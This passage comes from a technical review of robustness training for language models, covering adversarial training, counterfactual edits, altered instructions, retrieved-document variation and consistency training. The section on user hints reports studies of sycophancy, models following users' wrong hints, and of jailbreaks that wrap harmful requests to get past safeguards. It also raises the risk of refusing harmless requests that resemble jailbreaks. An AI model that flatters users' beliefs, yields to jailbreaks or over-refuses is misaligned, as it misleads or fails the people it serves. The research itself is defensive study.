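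On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8, though that result combines seven models for each task. The table gives BERT's results on six of the tasks. All are accuracies except the grammaticality score, which is a correlation.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary training | FreeLB |
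|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 364,000 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 84.6 | 85.7 |

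#### Why accuracy rose

A shortage of data may partly explain why adversarial training helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training also helped image classifiers that had few examples, and the largest gain here, 3.7 points, was on RTE, a small dataset. But the smallest dataset in the table shows a loss, and the largest shows a gain of 1.1 points.

Robustness and accuracy don't always rise together in results from Zhu and colleagues, although the figures come from only a few models. They suggest that greater robustness itself makes a model better on new text. They measured robustness by searching for the small change to each text's embeddings that raised the loss most. On CoLA, standard adversarial training made the model about 20 times more vulnerable by this measure than ordinary training did, yet its score rose from 69.9 to 70.8. On MRPC, FreeLB reduced the vulnerability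 by nearly two-thirds, but the score fell from 91.7 to 91.2.

The changes may also have been too mild to create a conflict. On RTE, the worst change within the limits tested raised the ordinary model's loss by a median of only about 0.0005. By contrast, the attacks on images reduced ordinary networks' accuracy almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues' claim that their adversary is stronger than one confined to real words holds only if the limit is large enough for it to reach the embeddings of other words.

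These FreeLB experiments did not measure accuracy on altered text. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) measured it for FreeLB++, a version that searches a larger region around each text. Its accuracy against TextFooler, a program that searches for word substitutions that cause errors, was 13.6% higher than the previous best. Standard accuracy on a set of news articles rose by 0.6%. Larger changes therefore did not reduce standard accuracy in this case, which weakens the explanation that FreeLB's changes were too mild to do so. Researchers still use FreeLB as a point of comparison, for example in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026).

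### Edits that reverse the label

In one form of counterfactual augmentation, people edit a text as little as possible to reverse its label, for example by making a positive film review negative. Both versions go into the training data. Anything the editor left unchanged, such as the film's genre, then appears once with each label and no longer predicts the label. Feder and colleagues describe manual edits as accurate and effective but expensive.

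Whether this helps on new kinds of text depends on which parts of the text the editors leave unchanged. Suppose $y$ is a reviewer's opinion of a film, $x_1$ measures the words that state the opinion, and $x_2$ measures the tone of the plot summary, with the same variances and noise as in the earlier essay-length example. An editor reverses the stated opinion but leaves the summary unchanged. The covariance between $x_2$ and the label is then 1 in the originals and $-1$ in the edited copies, so it averages zero.

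Training on both gives $x_1$ a weight of 1/2 and $x_2$ a weight of 0, the same result as when every essay had a random length, and error on the originals increases by the same amount. If $x_2$ measured genre instead, and genre predicted opinion only in the training data, the model would be right to ignore it. But if the tone of a summary reflects the reviewer's opinion everywhere, the model has lost a useful predictor and will do worse on unfamiliar reviews too.

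In the 2020 experiments described earlier, replacing the words that didn't justify the label slightly improved accuracy on unfamiliar text in one case and lowered it in another.

Feder and colleagues use a language model to rewrite clinical notes in a particular caregiver's style, without manual editing. They give the model notes that the caregiver wrote about similar patients. A second version of the method works on numerical representations of the notes. It finds a similar patient whom that caregiver treated, measures how the representation of that patient's notes changed between visits, and adds the same change to the representation of the original patient's earlier note. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data than other methods of learning invariance.

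### Language models and altered instructions

An error in a language model's instructions can affect every input that it processes. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, using a search for the typos or word substitutions that lowered accuracy most. They report the share of accuracy lost:

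$$\text{performance drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}$$

| Method | Drop from word substitutions | Drop from typos |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Train for similar internal representations of both instructions | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Ask the model to repair the instruction first | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Train the model to repair instructions first | 7.2% | 3.0% |

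Agrawal and colleagues say that every method had a negligible effect on accuracy with clean instructions. Repairing the text worked better overall than training a model to ignore the damage, perhaps because repair leaves clean instructions almost unchanged.

In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each new text several times in the style of a classifier's training data, then combined the classifier's outputs. This raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 4.5 percentage points, with no average loss on familiar ones. Using random word substitutions instead lowered accuracy on unfamiliar text by half a percentage point.

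#### Training on the altered instructions

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes the simpler approach of altering 25% to 100% of the instructions in a language model's training data. The researchers conclude that this may make models more resilient to noisy requests.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, trained six code-writing models separately on one clean dataset and 32 altered ones, producing 198 trained models. The alterations included typos, synonyms and changes of tense in the description of the program to write. Compared with training on clean data, training on altered data usually lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 1% to 3%, but it also lowered their measure of the harm done by altered descriptions, usually by 4% to 6%. Robustness improved most in the models that had been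 least robust, and some models also did better on clean descriptions.

Both the loss and the gain were larger in some experiments from *Surprisingly Fragile* (Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied two models that answer questions about images, videos and recorded speech. They used Llama-2 to write ten paraphrases of each question, then trained the models either on the original questions or on three paraphrases in place of each original. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a correct answer.

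| Model and material | Trained on originals: original questions | Trained on originals: paraphrases | Trained on paraphrases: original questions | Trained on paraphrases: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFASys, images | 71.0 | 45.7 | 66.5 | 69.6 |
| OFASys, videos | 45.2 | 2.4 | 44.7 | 38.6 |
| OFASys, speech | 16.7 | 11.9 | 37.5 | 43.7 |
| Unified-IO 2, images | 74.0 | 37.5 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
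| Unified-IO 2, videos | 49.3 | 13.9 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Unified-IO 2, speech | 8.8 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |

For images and videos, training on paraphrases lowered scores on original questions by 0.5 to 4.5 points and raised scores on paraphrases by 24 to 36 points. For speech, it raised both scores. More training alone doesn't explain this, because repeating each original question three times gave much worse results.

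The gains on paraphrases may be somewhat inflated, because Llama-2 generated the paraphrases for both training and testing. Some of them are odd, such as "what is the person's clutch?" for "What is the person holding?" Training on this kind of wording helps a model on similar test questions, but real users are unlikely to write this way.

#### NVIDIA's training mixture

NVIDIA varies the instructions in training data for its Nemotron language models. In *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, the company's own account, Nathawani reports that early versions scored 82% on science and mathematics questions when told to "Select the best answer" but 74% when asked "Which of the following is true?" The largest difference was 15 points. According to Nathawani, the models could solve the problems but sometimes gave the answer in the wrong format, which made the automatic scoring fail.

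To correct this, a language model writes about 1,000 instructions that differ in tone, length, answer format and position relative to the question. Automatic judges reject the roughly 15% to 20% that fail at least one check, for example because the format instruction doesn't match the pattern the scoring program looks for. In the final mixture, a quarter of the multiple-choice questions have a standard instruction and the rest have a varied one.

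NVIDIA chose this proportion through internal tests. Nathawani reports that too much variety made the models worse with the standard instruction, while too little left them sensitive to wording. The account gives no post-training scores on either standard or varied instructions, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

### Irrelevant variation in retrieved documents

Language models often answer questions using documents found by a search engine. The same facts may appear in simple or technical language, or as plain text or HTML. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied Wikipedia passages in these ways. To check that a change was harmless, they used a language model to test whether the original and changed passages implied each other, and a program to confirm that the correct answer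 was still there.

Their main measure is the share of questions that the model gets right both before and after the change, or wrong both times. Average accuracy again doesn't show much of the instability. On questions that Mistral-7B could also answer from memory, its accuracy was 73.0% with the original passages and 73.4% with simplified ones, but simplification changed 7.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong.

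The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on over 30,000 examples, pairing each question with both versions of a passage. In supervised training, the model learned to give the correct answer with either version. In DPO, it learned to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which correctness stayed the same.

| Change to the passage | Wikipedia: before | Wikipedia: supervised | Wikipedia: DPO | Web pages: before | Web pages: supervised | Web pages: DPO |
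|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or more complex style | 10.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 15.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Different sentence order | 20.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| Different file format | 24.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Added date or source | 94.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

The starting figures for Wikipedia are low because the researchers selected cases where models had been unstable. The web pages, which have a different set of questions, are a better guide to ordinary use. On those pages, supervised training reduced the average instability rate from 7.6% to 5.9%, and DPO reduced it to 4.0%.

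This comparison reports only stability, not accuracy on original or altered passages after training. When Mistral-7B could rely on neither the passage nor its memory, its stability was about 99%, because it was almost always wrong on both versions. Training on correct answers should make such consistent errors less likely, but confirming that would require the accuracy figures.

### Hints from the user

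Language models often change their answer when a user adds a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training, a relative of consistency regularization, teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first trained the model to answer the prompt with the hint as it had answered the prompt without it. The second trained the model to have similar internal activations on both prompts. The two worked equally well against sycophancy, the habit of adopting users' beliefs. The first worked better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards.

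Irpan and colleagues argue that training on the model's own responses avoids the loss of ability that outdated training data can cause. However, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later found some loss in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods: the two from Irpan and colleagues, one that matched the models' attention patterns, and one that used reinforcement learning to make the models give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

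All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint of the kind used in training. On Gemma, two methods removed at least three-quarters of this behaviour, and the other two removed about half. Accuracy on questions without hints fell by at most 5 percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the tests don't measure whether such training makes a model refuse harmless requests. That risk matters more for training against jailbreaks, since some harmless requests resemble jailbreaks.

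#### When the hint is right

On questions that a model got wrong by itself, the training also reduced the influence of correct hints, about as much as that of wrong ones. One cause is that the training target was the model's own answer. Of the 1,213 training questions, 239 came with a correct hint, but Gemma's own answer contradicted that hint in 144 cases, so the training taught it to repeat a mistake. When Gupta and colleagues changed the targets to account for whether the hint was right, the training mostly became less effective against wrong hints too.

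Whether the training improves accuracy on questions with hints depends on how often users are right. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without hints and $q$ the probability that a hint is correct, whether or not the model knows the answer. Suppose that training lowers the rate of following wrong hints by $h$ on questions the model knows, and the rate of following correct hints by $g$ on questions it doesn't. Accuracy then changes by

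$$(1-q)\,a\,h - q\,(1-a)\,g.$$

In most of the comparisons, $g$ was between 1.1 and 1.4 times $h$. If $g$ is 1.2 times $h$ and a model is right 60% of the time by itself, training it to ignore users' hints raises accuracy only when fewer than about 56% of the hints are correct. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 77%. The training is therefore better suited to models that are right more often than their users.

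### Changes not used in training

In the cyberbullying study, robustness carried over well between different kinds of word substitution. Training on BERT's substitutions raised detection by 19.5 points when BERT also altered the test messages, and by an average of 15.8 points across seven other methods of altering them. The gain was only 3.1 points on messages that GPT-2 had written as continuations of bullying posts, which differ far more from the originals. Reward models trained on paraphrases also became more robust to several other fixed changes, but barely more robust to edits found by a search.

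Gupta and colleagues tested consistency-trained models on five new kinds of misleading cue, such as a false earlier answer in the conversation or a set of wrong worked examples. The improvement was smaller than for the hint used in training, and on Llama, training the model to repeat its own answers barely helped.

Even moving a familiar hint could undo much of the benefit. The training hints all came before the question. In one comparison of equally persuasive hints, matching Llama's activations reduced how often it followed wrong hints by 82% when the hints came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after. The effect of reinforcement learning on Llama depended much less on the hint's position.

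On Gemma, reinforcement learning also appeared to carry over well, but much of the apparent improvement came from a preference for one letter. The trained model answered D on 54% of questions that had no hints. A model that usually answers D will seem to resist hints for A, B or C, even if it has learned nothing about judging them.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Before training, these heads carried the hint to the answer. After training, resetting them to their state without the hint still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training therefore weakened the hint's effect without removing the mechanism behind it, which may be why hints in new positions could still change the answer.
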